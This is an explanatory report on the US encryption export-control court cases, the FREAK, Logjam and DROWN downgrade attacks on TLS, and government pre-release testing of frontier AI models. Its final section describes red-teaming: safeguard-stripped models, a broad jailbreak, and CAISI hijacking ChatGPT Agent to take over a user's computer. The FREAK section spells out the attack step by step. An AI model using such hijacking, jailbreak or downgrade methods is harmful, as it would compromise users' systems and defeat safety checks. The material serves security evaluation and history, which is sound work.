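In June 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released a free program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which let ordinary people encrypt their email with public-key cryptography. Other people posted it on the internet, and copies soon spread abroad. In early 1993 US customs agents began investigating whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him or explaining why. By then he had spent three years under threat of prison while PGP kept spreading, and no court had decided whether posting a program online was an export.

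In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could read easily. Zimmermann's company did the same with a later version in 1997. Volunteers in Europe scanned the pages, corrected the errors and compiled a working program. This legally avoided the need for an export licence, because the export rules by then exempted source code printed on paper.

### Karn and the disk

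In 1994 Karn, an engineer, tested the same distinction by asking the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that printed the source code of several ciphers. The department answered that the book was in the public domain and needed no licence. Karn then asked about a disk containing the same code. The department ruled that the disk was a munition, reasoning that each program was now in its own file and therefore easy to compile.

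In March 1996 Judge Charles Richey, of the federal district court in Washington, ruled for the government. He assumed that the code was speech but found that officials were restricting it to keep working encryption from foreign intelligence targets, not to suppress its ideas. A disk would have let those targets use the code without typing it in. Richey therefore applied a lenient test from a 1968 case about a man who burned his draft card. Under that test, the government may restrict speech as a side effect of pursuing an important aim unrelated to suppressing speech, if it restricts no more than necessary. He declined to second-guess the President on whether the controls were needed.

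The typing was a barrier, though a small one, as the PGP volunteers later showed. The appeals court never fully reviewed Richey's ruling. It sent the case back in January 1997 because the President had just put most encryption under the Commerce Department's rules.

### What Bernstein asked to publish

Bernstein was a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, when he devised Snuffle, a cipher built from a hash function. A hash function condenses a message into a short fingerprint from which nobody can feasibly recover the message. The export rules did not generally control hash functions, so Snuffle showed how to turn an uncontrolled product into a controlled one. Bernstein described the cipher in an academic paper and in two programs, one to encrypt and one to decrypt.

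In June 1992 Bernstein asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish his paper and two programs on Snuffle, his encryption method. As Patel recounts, the department replied that Snuffle was a munition, but Bernstein could not tell whether that included the paper. In July 1993 he asked again, listing five separate items: the paper, the two programs, and two sets of instructions in English, one for using Snuffle and one for programming a computer to run it. The department answered that all five were "defense articles".

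Bernstein sued in February 1995. Four months later, the State Department wrote that it had meant to restrict only the two programs and that the paper did not appear to be controlled. For about 20 months, he had had good reason to believe that he needed an arms licence to publish a mathematics paper, so the government had delayed the paper without meaning to censor it.

### The district rulings of 1996 and 1997

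Judge Marilyn Hall Patel heard the case in San Francisco. In April 1996 she became the first judge to hold that source code was speech under the First Amendment, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. That December, she ruled that the State Department's licensing of encryption software was an unlawful prior restraint.

The government told Patel that its rules had nothing to do with the ideas in the code, much the same argument that had persuaded Richey. Patel replied that this misunderstood the law on permits. A permit system without safeguards is invalid, whatever its purpose, because it lets officials favour some speakers or silence one by delaying. The two judges reached opposite results on the same regulations within nine months largely because Richey concentrated on what the government was trying to control and Patel on the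 method it used.

Bernstein also claimed a right to speak confidentially, which would have protected encryption because it keeps messages private. Patel did not rule on that claim, and held instead that Snuffle was protected because its code was itself speech.

By then, President Clinton had ordered regulation of most encryption moved to the Commerce Department, so Bernstein challenged the new rules as well. Patel (1997) struck them down in August in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*, noting that they treated encryption software more strictly than other software. Her order protected Bernstein and anyone else who wanted to use, discuss or publish his program. She suspended it two weeks later while the government appealed.

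### The 1999 appeal

On 6 May 1999 three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld Patel's decision by two votes to one. Fletcher (1999), in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, compared the Commerce Department's rules with *Freedman*'s conditions:

| *Freedman* condition | Commerce Department rules |
|---|---|
| A short, fixed time | Officials had 90 days to decide or refer the application to the President, who had no deadline; an internal appeal had only to finish "within a reasonable time" |
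| Prompt court review | None |
| Government must go to court and prove its case | The applicant had to persuade officials |

The rules also gave officials almost unlimited discretion. They could refuse any export they judged inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, and the regulations contained no more specific standard.

This mattered only if source code was expression. Fletcher reasoned that cryptographers write source code to explain their methods precisely to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. A colleague can also compile the code to test whether the idea works. The government argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a machine directly. Fletcher replied that a computer cannot run source code until somebody compiles it. She added that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and that the government surely could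 not license speech for that reason. People now direct computers in ordinary English every day.

Fletcher stressed that her ruling was narrow. She did not hold that all software was expressive, and she left open whether compiled programs, which people rarely read, had any protection. But she upheld Patel's whole order, which covered those programs too, because the regulations treated the items together and she would not rewrite them line by line.

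Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He accepted that Bernstein used code to express ideas but thought that most people who export encryption code want to keep messages secret, so exporting it was more like supplying a tool than like speaking. He would have rejected Bernstein's facial challenge, which asked the court to strike down the rules for everyone, and let him argue that applying them to his own academic work was unlawful. The third judge, Myron Bright, joined Fletcher but saw merit in Nelson's point and suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case.

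Nelson was probably right about most users, but his solution would have helped academics less. Each might have had to sue before publishing, and fear of a long case is one reason people censor themselves. He also relied on the exemption for printed code as evidence that the government was not trying to suppress ideas. This is fair evidence of its motives, but the exemption also suggests that the controls did little to stop anyone with a scanner. Officials seem to have noticed this, because they reserved the right to restrict print that was easy to scan.

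### How the case ended

The decision stood for less than five months. On 30 September 1999 the Ninth Circuit's judges voted to rehear the case before a larger panel, and the order in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (Hug, 1999) withdrew the May opinion. The rehearing never took place. In January 2000 the government let programmers post public source code without prior review, and in April the court sent the case back to Patel.

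Bernstein still objected to the new rules. In a letter that January, his lawyers complained that he had to notify the government when he posted code online but not when he published the same code on paper. At a hearing in October 2002, Justice Department lawyer Anthony Coppolino assured Patel that officials did not want an email every time researchers at a conference changed an algorithm. Patel dismissed the claims against the Commerce Department in July 2003, and those against the State Department in October, according to LWN, a news site for open-source programmers. *CRYPTO CASE ON INDEFINITE HOLD* (Bernstein, 2003) quotes her finding that he could return to court if he faced "a concrete threat of enforcement". After more than eight years, Bernstein was free to do his research but had no final judgment on the rules.

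### Junger and what the courts settled

Junger, who taught law in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for his course on computers and the law. Commerce officials told him that he could export his printed textbook without a licence but would need one for the programs. In 1998 a district judge ruled against him, reasoning that people export encryption code overwhelmingly "to transfer functions, not to communicate ideas".

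The Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, reversed that decision on 4 April 2000. According to *Cold War encryption laws stand, but not as firmly* (McCullagh, 2003), the court held that the First Amendment protects source code as "an expressive means for the exchange of information and ideas about computer programming". It compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate.

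The same judges said the government could regulate what the code does. They adopted the lenient test that Richey had used, under which national security might outweigh a programmer's interest in publishing. But officials would have to show that the harm was real and that their rules would reduce it. Because the encryption controls had just changed, the judges did not apply the test to them and sent the case back to the district court.

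The encryption suits therefore produced little binding law. *Junger* is binding precedent in four states that source code is protected speech, but it did not strike down any export rule. The Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Bernstein* found the licensing system unconstitutional, but the court withdrew the opinion, so it is no longer binding. Patel's and Richey's rulings do not bind other judges. The Supreme Court did not hear any of the three cases.

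A 2002 Supreme Court decision also weakened part of Fletcher's reasoning. In a case about permits for rallies in Chicago's parks, the Court held that *Freedman*'s conditions do not apply to permit systems that do not depend on the content of speech. The government could argue that licensing encryption code is such a system because it depends only on what the code does. It would have more trouble defending the vague standard and the lack of court review, since the Court still required clear standards and effective review for park permits.

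### Why the government changed the rules

McCullagh reports that observers credited the three suits with forcing the government to scale back its controls. The timing partly supports this. In November 1996, seven months after Patel first held that code was speech, Clinton issued an order declaring that encryption software had to be controlled because of its "functional capacity", not its informational value. The wording reads like preparation for a First Amendment case. Bernstein's lawyers complained that the government kept changing the rules to derail his suit, and the changes did repeatedly spare the government a final ruling.

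All three suits were mainly about public source code, and they best explain why the government exempted it in January 2000. If the larger panel had agreed with Fletcher, the government might have lost all power to license such code. It avoided that risk by giving up prior review before the panel ruled, and it kept a notice requirement.

The lawsuits contributed much less to the freedom to sell finished products with keys of any length. Companies wanted to sell compiled programs, which Fletcher's reasoning did not clearly protect, and no exporter could rely on Patel's order because she had suspended it. Business had more influence on this change. Software companies had lobbied for years, and by 1999 more than half the members of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to relax the controls. The White House announced the new policy on 16 September 1999, two weeks before the Ninth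 Circuit agreed to rehear *Bernstein*. Without the lawsuits, the government would probably still have freed most commercial encryption around that time, but it might have kept prior review of source code for longer.

### From DVDs to printed guns

Later courts have generally accepted that code can be speech while letting governments restrict what it does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), film companies sued Eric Corley, the publisher of a hacker magazine, for posting DeCSS, a program that removed the encryption from DVDs. A 1998 copyright law banned distributing such tools. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the First Amendment covered the program but upheld an order to remove it from Corley's website. The judges compared DeCSS to a skeleton key and reasoned that the order targeted the program's ability to unlock films, not anything it expressed. Unlike Bernstein,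 Corley published first, and a judge heard his case before ordering him to stop.

A dispute over gun files brought the arms-export rules back to court. In 2013 the State Department told Defense Distributed, a Texas company, to take down files for making a plastic pistol with a 3D printer while the department decided whether the company needed a licence to publish them. People had already downloaded the files about 100,000 times. The company sued, and in 2016 the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, refused to let it publish the files while the case continued. Two of the three judges reasoned that the restriction on the company's speech would be temporary if it later won, but that files put online could not be recalled. They did not decide whether the files were protected speech.

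The federal government settled in 2018. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) recounts that later that year New Jersey made it a crime to give digital instructions for printing a gun to anyone in the state who was not a registered or licensed manufacturer. Defense Distributed sued again, together with the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group.

Defense Distributed lost in the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, on 12 February 2026. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Krause (2026) held that the First Amendment covers some code but not "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use". The company's files ranged from plain-text documents about gun laws to designs ready for 3D printing, and its complaint did not explain what each technical file did. The company had declined the trial judge's invitation to add details,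 so Krause could not tell whether the files counted as speech and upheld the dismissal of the case.

The Third Circuit did not decide whether New Jersey's law would be valid if the files were speech. Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution*, from a group that supports gun control, therefore goes too far in taking the ruling to confirm that states may restrict such files. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) concludes that the decision improved technology companies' chances of protecting their code, provided they can show it is expressive. Programmers still have to show more under this ruling than under *Junger*. The Sixth Circuit treated source code as expressive in general, while a programmer in the Third Circuit has to show how people use the particular code, or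 mean to use it, to communicate.

Knapp (2026) reported in *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions* that the court refused a rehearing in April. In August, Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more". Edwards (2026) reported in September, in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*, that the Court had ordered New Jersey to respond, a step it often takes before deciding whether to hear a case. If the Court hears this one, it will consider much the same question that Bright thought in 1999 it should.

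## What the controls did to security and to the software industry

By January 2000 the government had dropped most of its limits on encryption exports, but the weak encryption those limits had required stayed in web software for another 15 years. In 2015 and 2016, researchers used it to break connections between browsers and servers that both supported strong encryption.

### Why export-grade encryption outlived the rules

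Browsers and web servers protect their connections with a protocol called TLS. Netscape designed the early versions, known as SSL, in the mid-1990s. Because American servers had to work with both the domestic browser and the weaker export one, the designers had the browser send a list of the cipher suites it supports and let the server pick one. A cipher suite is a combination of methods for exchanging keys and encrypting data. Some suites existed only to meet the export limits of 512 bits for exchanging keys and 40 bits for encrypting data.

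TLS 1.0, published in 1999, still included the export suites, although the US government was already relaxing the rules. The next version deprecated them in 2006, and the main browsers stopped offering them. But the shared code libraries that most programs use for TLS kept the code for them, and many server operators left them enabled. Adrian (2016), in *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*, recalls the conventional advice that a server should support every cipher for compatibility. This seemed harmless because a modern browser never asked for a weak suite, so its connections should never have used one.

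### One connection, forced down to 512 bits

In one common kind of TLS connection, the server sends a certificate containing its long-term RSA public key, typically 2,048 bits long. The browser generates a random secret and encrypts it with that key, and both sides calculate their session keys from the secret. Each side then uses the new keys to send a checksum of the messages exchanged so far, so that the other can detect tampering.

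An export suite added a step. The server created a second RSA key of only 512 bits, signed it with the long-term key and sent it to the browser, which used the short key to encrypt the secret. Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues (2017), in *A Messy State of the Union*, tested TLS libraries by sending them messages in the wrong order. Several libraries accepted the short key even when the browser had asked for ordinary RSA. The researchers named the resulting attack FREAK, for "factoring RSA export keys". It works like this:

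1. A browser asks a server for a connection with ordinary RSA. An attacker who controls part of the network between them, such as a café's wireless router, changes the request to export RSA.
2. The server agrees and sends its 512-bit key, signed with its long-term key.
3. The attacker changes the reply to say that the server chose ordinary RSA, and passes on the short key. The browser should reject a key it did not ask for. Because of the bug, it checks the signature, which is genuine, and accepts the key.
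4. The browser encrypts its secret with the 512-bit key. The attacker, who has already broken that key, decrypts the secret and calculates the session keys.
5. The attacker forges the final checksums, so neither side notices that the other saw a different conversation.

The attacker can now read and change everything the two sides send, while the browser shows a secure connection.

Breaking an RSA key means finding the two prime numbers whose product is part of the public key. Researchers first did this for a 512-bit key in 1999, in a large academic project that took months. *Attack of the week* (Green, 2015) reports that by 2015 Nadia Heninger of the University of Pennsylvania could do it in about seven and a half hours on rented Amazon computers, for $104. That was still too slow to attack a connection as it happened. But because generating RSA keys takes computation, the popular Apache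 server software made one 512-bit export key when it started and reused it until it was restarted. An attacker who broke that key could then attack the server's connections for days.

The researchers demonstrated FREAK on the NSA's public website. As Green concedes, an outside company, Akamai, ran the site, so the researchers had not broken into the agency.

### Logjam and DROWN

Unlike FREAK, which needed a bug in the browser, Logjam worked against browsers that followed the standard correctly. It attacked Diffie–Hellman key exchange, in which the two sides agree on a prime number *p* and a base *g*. The browser picks a secret number *a* and sends *g*^*a* mod *p*, the remainder after dividing *g*^*a* by *p*. The server does the same with its own secret, *b*, and both can then calculate *g*^*ab* mod *p*. An eavesdropper has to work out *a* or *b* from the numbers sent, which is impractical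 if *p* is long enough, but export suites limited *p* to 512 bits.

Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, explain that the server signs *p* and *g* but not the name of the suite it chose. An attacker can therefore ask the server for an export suite, as in FREAK, and tell the browser that the server chose an ordinary one. The browser receives a correctly signed 512-bit prime and cannot tell that it belongs to an export suite. Browser makers could respond only by refusing all short primes.

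Most of the work of breaking Diffie–Hellman depends only on the prime *p*, and many servers used the same primes. Of the popular sites that supported the export suite, 92 percent used one of two primes, one of which was written into many versions of Apache. Adrian and colleagues spent a week on each, using about 89,000 hours of processor time. After that, they could break a connection in about 70 seconds. Browsers usually time out sooner, but the researchers could keep a Firefox connection open indefinitely by sending harmless warning messages.

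The DROWN attack (Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues, 2016) could decrypt a connection that used a 2,048-bit key and no export suite. It exploited servers that still accepted SSL 2.0, Netscape's protocol of 1995. The attacker records about 1,000 modern connections, each containing a secret encrypted with the server's RSA key. The attacker then alters one of these secrets and sends it to the server as if opening a 40-bit connection under the old protocol. The server decrypts it and immediately replies with a message encrypted under a key with only 40 secret bits, which the attacker finds by brute force.

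The attacker sends the same altered secret a second time. If it decrypts to something in the right format, the server uses the same 40 bits again. Otherwise, the server generates a new random key, a precaution that programmers had added against an attack published in 1998. The attacker compares the two replies to learn whether the format was right, and each altered secret with the right format narrows down the original. After about 40,000 connections to the server and 2^50 trial decryptions, roughly a thousand times the work of searching for one 40-bit key, the attacker can read one of the 1,000 recorded connections, which may be enough because a single connection can contain a password.

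| | FREAK | Logjam | DROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened part | 512-bit RSA key | 512-bit Diffie–Hellman prime | 40-bit cipher key |
| Main flaw | Browsers' TLS software | TLS protocol | SSL 2.0 protocol |
| Share of servers with trusted certificates exposed | 36.7% | 3.4% | 22% |
| Share of the million most popular sites exposed | 9.6% | 8.4% | 25% |
| Computing needed | 7.5 hours and $104 per server key | A week per prime, then 70 seconds per connection | Under 8 hours and $440 per decrypted connection |

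The percentages come from scans of the whole internet and of popular sites, so they are unusually reliable. But they measure the share of servers that attackers could have exploited, not how many people had data stolen. FREAK also required a vulnerable browser. Adrian reports that 18 percent of 1.2 million visits to a test page came from vulnerable software, but he warns that the visitors were not a representative sample and that browser makers were already releasing patches. None of the three papers reports that a criminal or a spy had used the attack.

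### The rules and the neglect

The protocols included the weak options because of the export rules. Adrian points out that engineers drafted SSL 3.0 while the courts were hearing *Bernstein*, and argues that FREAK would not have existed if the government had lifted the rules by then. That seems right, because in the kind of connection that was attacked, the step that confused the browsers existed only for export keys.

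The 2015 Logjam study is the best measurement of how much exposure the export suites added. Adrian and colleagues scanned the million most popular sites and found that an attacker able to break any 512-bit prime could have forced 45,100 of them to use one. Only 118 would have used such a short prime without interference, so nearly all the exposure to 512-bit attacks came from the export option.

After January 2000 no American law required the export options for ordinary customers, so the rules do not explain why servers still had them. Operators could remove them quickly once they had a reason to. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned servers every day after the announcement of FREAK on 3 March 2015. Within a week, the share of trusted servers that accepted export RSA fell from 36.7 to 6.5 percent. Most of the exposed servers apparently belonged to companies such as Akamai that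 deliver web pages for many customers, so a few firms could repair millions of servers. By March 2016 the share was 1.8 percent.

DROWN owed more to careless maintenance. Experts had known since the 1990s that SSL 2.0 was insecure for reasons unrelated to key length. The volunteers behind OpenSSL, the most widely used TLS library, meant to disable SSL 2.0 by default in 2010, but a bug let an attacker select cipher suites that the operator had switched off. Operators also used one RSA key for several services. Only 17 percent of web servers accepted SSL 2.0 themselves, but 33 percent were exposed because they shared a key with a machine that did, often an old mail server. Such machines are hard to track down, and almost four weeks after DROWN was announced, 28 percent of web servers were still vulnerable.

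A faster version of DROWN did not need export-grade encryption and took less than a minute on one processor. It relied on another OpenSSL bug, in the code that let a browser send part of a key unencrypted. SSL 2.0 had that feature only for export-grade keys. The bug was the programmers' mistake, but they would not have needed that part of the protocol without the export rules.

The three attacks support the conclusion that a deliberate weakness in a shared protocol can endanger people it was never meant for, long after its purpose has gone, because no one is responsible for removing it. Green goes further and concludes that encryption backdoors "are never worth it", but that also depends on what the government gained, which none of the papers measured. Adrian adds that export-grade encryption was not a true backdoor. The NSA had no secret key, only more computing power than others, and by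 2015 anyone with about $100 could get enough to break the encryption.

### Counting foreign products

Software companies complained more about losing customers to foreign rivals than about security. Researchers made lists of these rivals to show that they existed. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) surveyed products developed outside the United States and found 805, from 35 countries. It reported that development was spreading to more countries and that products for encrypting email and private company networks were growing especially fast. The study appeared while companies were lobbying Congress to relax the controls, and a press report quoted in a SANS Institute paper described it as industry-sponsored.

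Bruce Schneier, whose textbook had featured in Philip Karn's lawsuit, repeated the exercise when the FBI was again asking for access to encrypted data. In *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016) listed every product they could find, a total of 865 from 55 countries, including 546 from outside the United States. Schneier argued that anyone who wanted to avoid an American backdoor could use a foreign product.

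The 1999 and 2016 surveys are good evidence that a determined buyer could get encryption elsewhere, but much weaker evidence of what the export controls did. About two-thirds of the products in the 2016 survey were still foreign, 16 years after the government freed most exports, so the foreign products of 1999 might have existed without the controls too. The 2016 survey found fewer foreign products than the 1999 survey, but this does not show that the foreign industry shrank. The researchers had no complete register to work from, and Schneier and colleagues found that very few of the 1999 products were still on sale.

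Like the earlier Trusted Information Systems count, these totals do not show how many people used each product. In *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products*, a paper for the free-market Cato Institute, Wolfe argued that foreign products were at least as good as American ones and that the controls were futile. But futile controls could hardly have done American companies much harm. The industry's complaint made sense only if customers bought foreign products for their encryption when they would otherwise have preferred American ones.

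### Lost sales and work sent abroad

Estimates of the lost sales were large and came mostly from groups with a stake in the result. In 1996 the Computer Systems Policy Project, a lobbying group of computer companies' chief executives, forecast that the controls would cost American firms $30 billion to $60 billion in revenue by 2000. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank with corporate backers, estimated that they would cost the American economy $35 billion to $96 billion over five years.

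These sums were far larger than the market for encryption software itself. Anyone estimating them had to assume that customers would reject whole computer systems because of weak encryption, and then guess how many would. Some customers certainly did. But American software companies grew rapidly in the late 1990s, so any sales they lost would have added to that growth, and sales figures don't record lost sales. Nobody has confirmed the lower estimates, though they may be right.

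The evidence is better for changes in how companies worked. Some sold one weak version everywhere, as the National Research Council had found, and some moved their programming abroad. Green writes that RSA Security, the leading American encryption company, hired foreign developers because it was easier to import strong encryption than to export it. In 1999 the company opened an Australian subsidiary and hired Eric Young and Tim Hudson, whose free encryption library had become the basis of OpenSSL.

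Open-source projects had a similar problem. Netscape had to remove the encryption from its browser's source code before publishing it in 1998, and programmers outside the United States soon added their own. Hecker (2000) wrote *Overview of U.S. Encryption Export Regulations (1999)* for Americans who wanted to join or sponsor such projects, and advised anyone planning to distribute encryption software to consult a lawyer. Volunteers rarely have a lawyer, so it was simpler to leave the encryption work to programmers abroad.

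The controls also shaped software written abroad by people over whom the American government had no legal power, because that software had to follow a shared standard. OpenSSL's code came from Australia, where American export licences did not apply, but it had to work with American browsers, so its programmers included the export suites. The software later turned out to be vulnerable to all three attacks.

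The harm to research is harder to trace because nobody has counted the papers or programs that people decided not to write. Some academics delayed publication or went to court, as Daniel Bernstein did. Foreign research clearly did not suffer in the same way. A Belgian design replaced DES, although NIST would probably have welcomed a foreign winner under any export rules.

### What the delay was worth to the NSA

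The controls mainly gained the government time. In *Privacy on the Line*, their history of the encryption dispute, Whitfield Diffie and Susan Landau argue that the export controls slowed the spread of strong encryption both at home and abroad. Even a few years' delay could be very valuable if it let the NSA keep reading a foreign ministry's messages or a terrorist's plans.

Officials have described the value of this very differently. In 1999 Barbara McNamara, the NSA's deputy director, told Congress that immediately freeing exports of strong encryption would significantly harm the agency's work and deprive it of essential intelligence. The government freed most of these exports within a year. In July 2015 Mike McConnell, who had run the NSA during the Clipper dispute, wrote in *The Washington Post* with two other former security officials that after the government lost that fight "the sky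 did not fall". They said the agencies had protected the country even better in the following years.

Both statements can be true. The NSA may have lost valuable sources but found others, since people were putting far more of their lives online. McNamara was defending her agency's powers, while McConnell and his co-authors had moved into business, where strong encryption was popular. None of them published evidence that would let an outsider compare the loss with the gain.

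Some evidence shows how the NSA adapted. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe a system for decrypting traffic on virtual private networks (VPNs), which companies use to connect their offices securely. Adrian and colleagues argue that the system's design is consistent with an attack on 1,024-bit Diffie–Hellman primes, twice as long as the export limit, though they acknowledge that the NSA might have another method. They estimate that hardware able to prepare the attack on one such prime in a year would cost about $13 million, a small sum for an agency with billions to spend. About two-thirds of the VPN servers they tested preferred the same prime. If they are right, the agency found a valuable weakness in encryption that no export rule had limited, because so many systems used the same prime.

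Outsiders cannot check the value of the delay. An agency that reveals which messages it read warns the senders to change their encryption. It may have learned the same facts from an informer or a stolen laptop, so a list of decrypted messages would not show how much depended on weak encryption. Even the agency can only guess which targets would have used strong encryption if it had come with their software. Foreign intelligence services could break the short keys too, and nobody has published an estimate of what they learned.

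### What remains unmeasured

Researchers have measured how many web servers were exposed and how much it cost to break the weakened keys. They have only inferred that users were harmed, that companies lost billions in sales and that the NSA gained important intelligence.

Every case lacks a comparison with an internet that developed without the controls. After 2000, companies could sell strong encryption almost anywhere, yet at the start of 2016 Firefox users still loaded more than half of their web pages without encryption. Cost, slower connections and indifference must explain much of that delay, and they were also factors in the 1990s. The export controls were therefore probably responsible for only part of that decade's weak encryption and of what the NSA could read because of it.

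## Voluntary government testing of frontier AI models before release

No federal law requires an American developer to show an AI model to the government before releasing it. Since 2024, leading developers have done so under voluntary agreements. In June 2026, OpenAI also limited a launch at officials' request, and critics began to doubt that the arrangement was still voluntary.

### From a reporting duty to signed agreements

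The government's first demand was that companies report on their largest models. President Joe Biden imposed this requirement in Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial supply. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, which would take 10,000 chips almost four months at 10^15 operations a second each. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department what training they planned, how they protected the weights, and what their own safety tests had found. They did not have to hand over the model or wait for a response before releasing it.

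A developer knows before training starts whether a model will cross such a threshold, but the amount of computing is a poor predictor of what the finished model can do. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs the encryption export rules, proposed making the reports quarterly. It had not issued a final rule when President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025.

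Testing continued after the repeal because it did not depend on the order's reporting requirement. The Commerce Department had created an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same month that Britain set up the body now called the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The American institute's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which date from August 2024 according to MeriTalk, gave it access to major new models before and after release.

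In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised at the time that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The testing continued, and on 5 May 2026 NIST announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST said CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. CAISI had also renegotiated the two older agreements to match the administration's priorities.

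### What the testers get and what they do

To measure what a model can do, testers need a version that doesn't refuse requests, and NIST reports that developers frequently supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed. Testers checking whether the safeguards work need the version that customers will get, and they can look for weaknesses faster if they know how its filters operate.

OpenAI and Anthropic described this kind of access in September 2025. OpenAI had given UK AISI prototypes of its safeguards and let it read the reasoning of the model that monitored for misuse. Anthropic had given testers versions of its system ranging from unprotected to fully protected, shown them how its filters scored their requests, and stayed in daily contact with them. Ordinary attackers have none of these advantages, so they might need much longer to find a flaw that testers find in a week.

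Specialists from across the government can join CAISI's evaluations, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Classified testing is useful when the right answers are secret, as in a test of whether a model can help design a weapon.

The simplest tests are questions with known answers. To test hacking ability, testers usually connect the model to a computer and give it a "capture the flag" challenge, in which it has to break into a deliberately flawed program and retrieve hidden text. Longer exercises simulate a company's whole network. To test safeguards, testers try to get the model to help with forbidden tasks, as an attacker would.

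Testers often have little time. The American and British institutes warned in their joint reports of 2024 that they had worked for a limited period with limited resources, so a longer effort might have found more. Testing can show that a model has a dangerous capability, but finding none may only mean that the testers ran out of time.

### What the tests have found

The two institutes tested OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, ahead of its release in December 2024. The US institute gave it 40 publicly available hacking challenges. It solved 18 (45 percent), while the best earlier model in the comparison solved 14. Three of the challenges that only o1 solved involved cryptography. With 40 tasks, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way, so the result was weak evidence that o1 was better at hacking in general. The institutes did not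 report any changes OpenAI made in response.

Tests of safeguards have led to clearer changes. In July 2025 CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that could operate a computer for its user. It used that access to learn how the system was built and then attacked the released product. It found two security flaws that OpenAI had at first thought harmless because of other protections. CAISI combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken over the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report.

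UK AISI spent months attacking the safeguards meant to stop OpenAI's models from helping with biological weapons, and sent the company more than a dozen reports. OpenAI changed some of its filters and policies in response. After government testers found a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of forbidden request, Anthropic rebuilt part of its safeguard system to block similar attacks as well.

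These accounts come from the companies themselves, which have little reason to publicise warnings they ignored. But the fixes were specific, and the testers could check them. The ChatGPT Agent case also suggests that early access can be useful even if it doesn't delay release. Early access helped CAISI find the flaws after launch, and OpenAI could fix them for all users because it hosted the product.

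### How Claude Mythos Preview changed the policy

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but chose not to make it generally available, citing a leap in its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had anything similar.

UK AISI tested Mythos Preview that month on a simulated 32-step attack, from first exploring a company's network to taking it over completely. The institute estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, and it could plausibly be between 7 and 65 percent. The simulated network also had no defenders watching for intruders,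 so the institute could not tell how the model would do against a well-protected company.

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence. It found that Mythos was markedly better at exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but that it was unclear how much better it was at finding them in practice. That is a smaller advance than some of the alarm implied, though seven months is a long time for people who have to repair software.

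The White House reacted within weeks. In late April its Office of the National Cyber Director held two meetings with technology companies and trade groups about the security risks of advanced models, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). It was also considering having the Pentagon lead safety tests of models that federal, state and local governments use. A day after that report, CAISI announced its three new agreements. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) calls them a sharp change from the earlier policy of "prioritizing rapid innovation without guardrails".

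The agreements extended voluntary testing that had been going on since 2024. The executive order that Trump signed on 2 June, after a postponement, was the larger change. An earlier draft reportedly gave the government 90 days to examine new models, which the final version cut to 30.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, covers the testing of new models. It assigns the work to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, with a deadline 60 days away, on 1 August. The three had to consult the Commerce Secretary, through the director of NIST, but the order never mentions CAISI, which had been doing such tests for nearly two years.

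CISA was poorly equipped to take on new work. The administration had cut its staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. This left the NSA with much of the relevant expertise as well as the decisive legal role.

Clause (a) requires the agencies to create a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of models, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The benchmark covers only hacking and leaves out biological weapons, which had figured in most earlier government testing. This is good evidence that Mythos Preview shaped the order.

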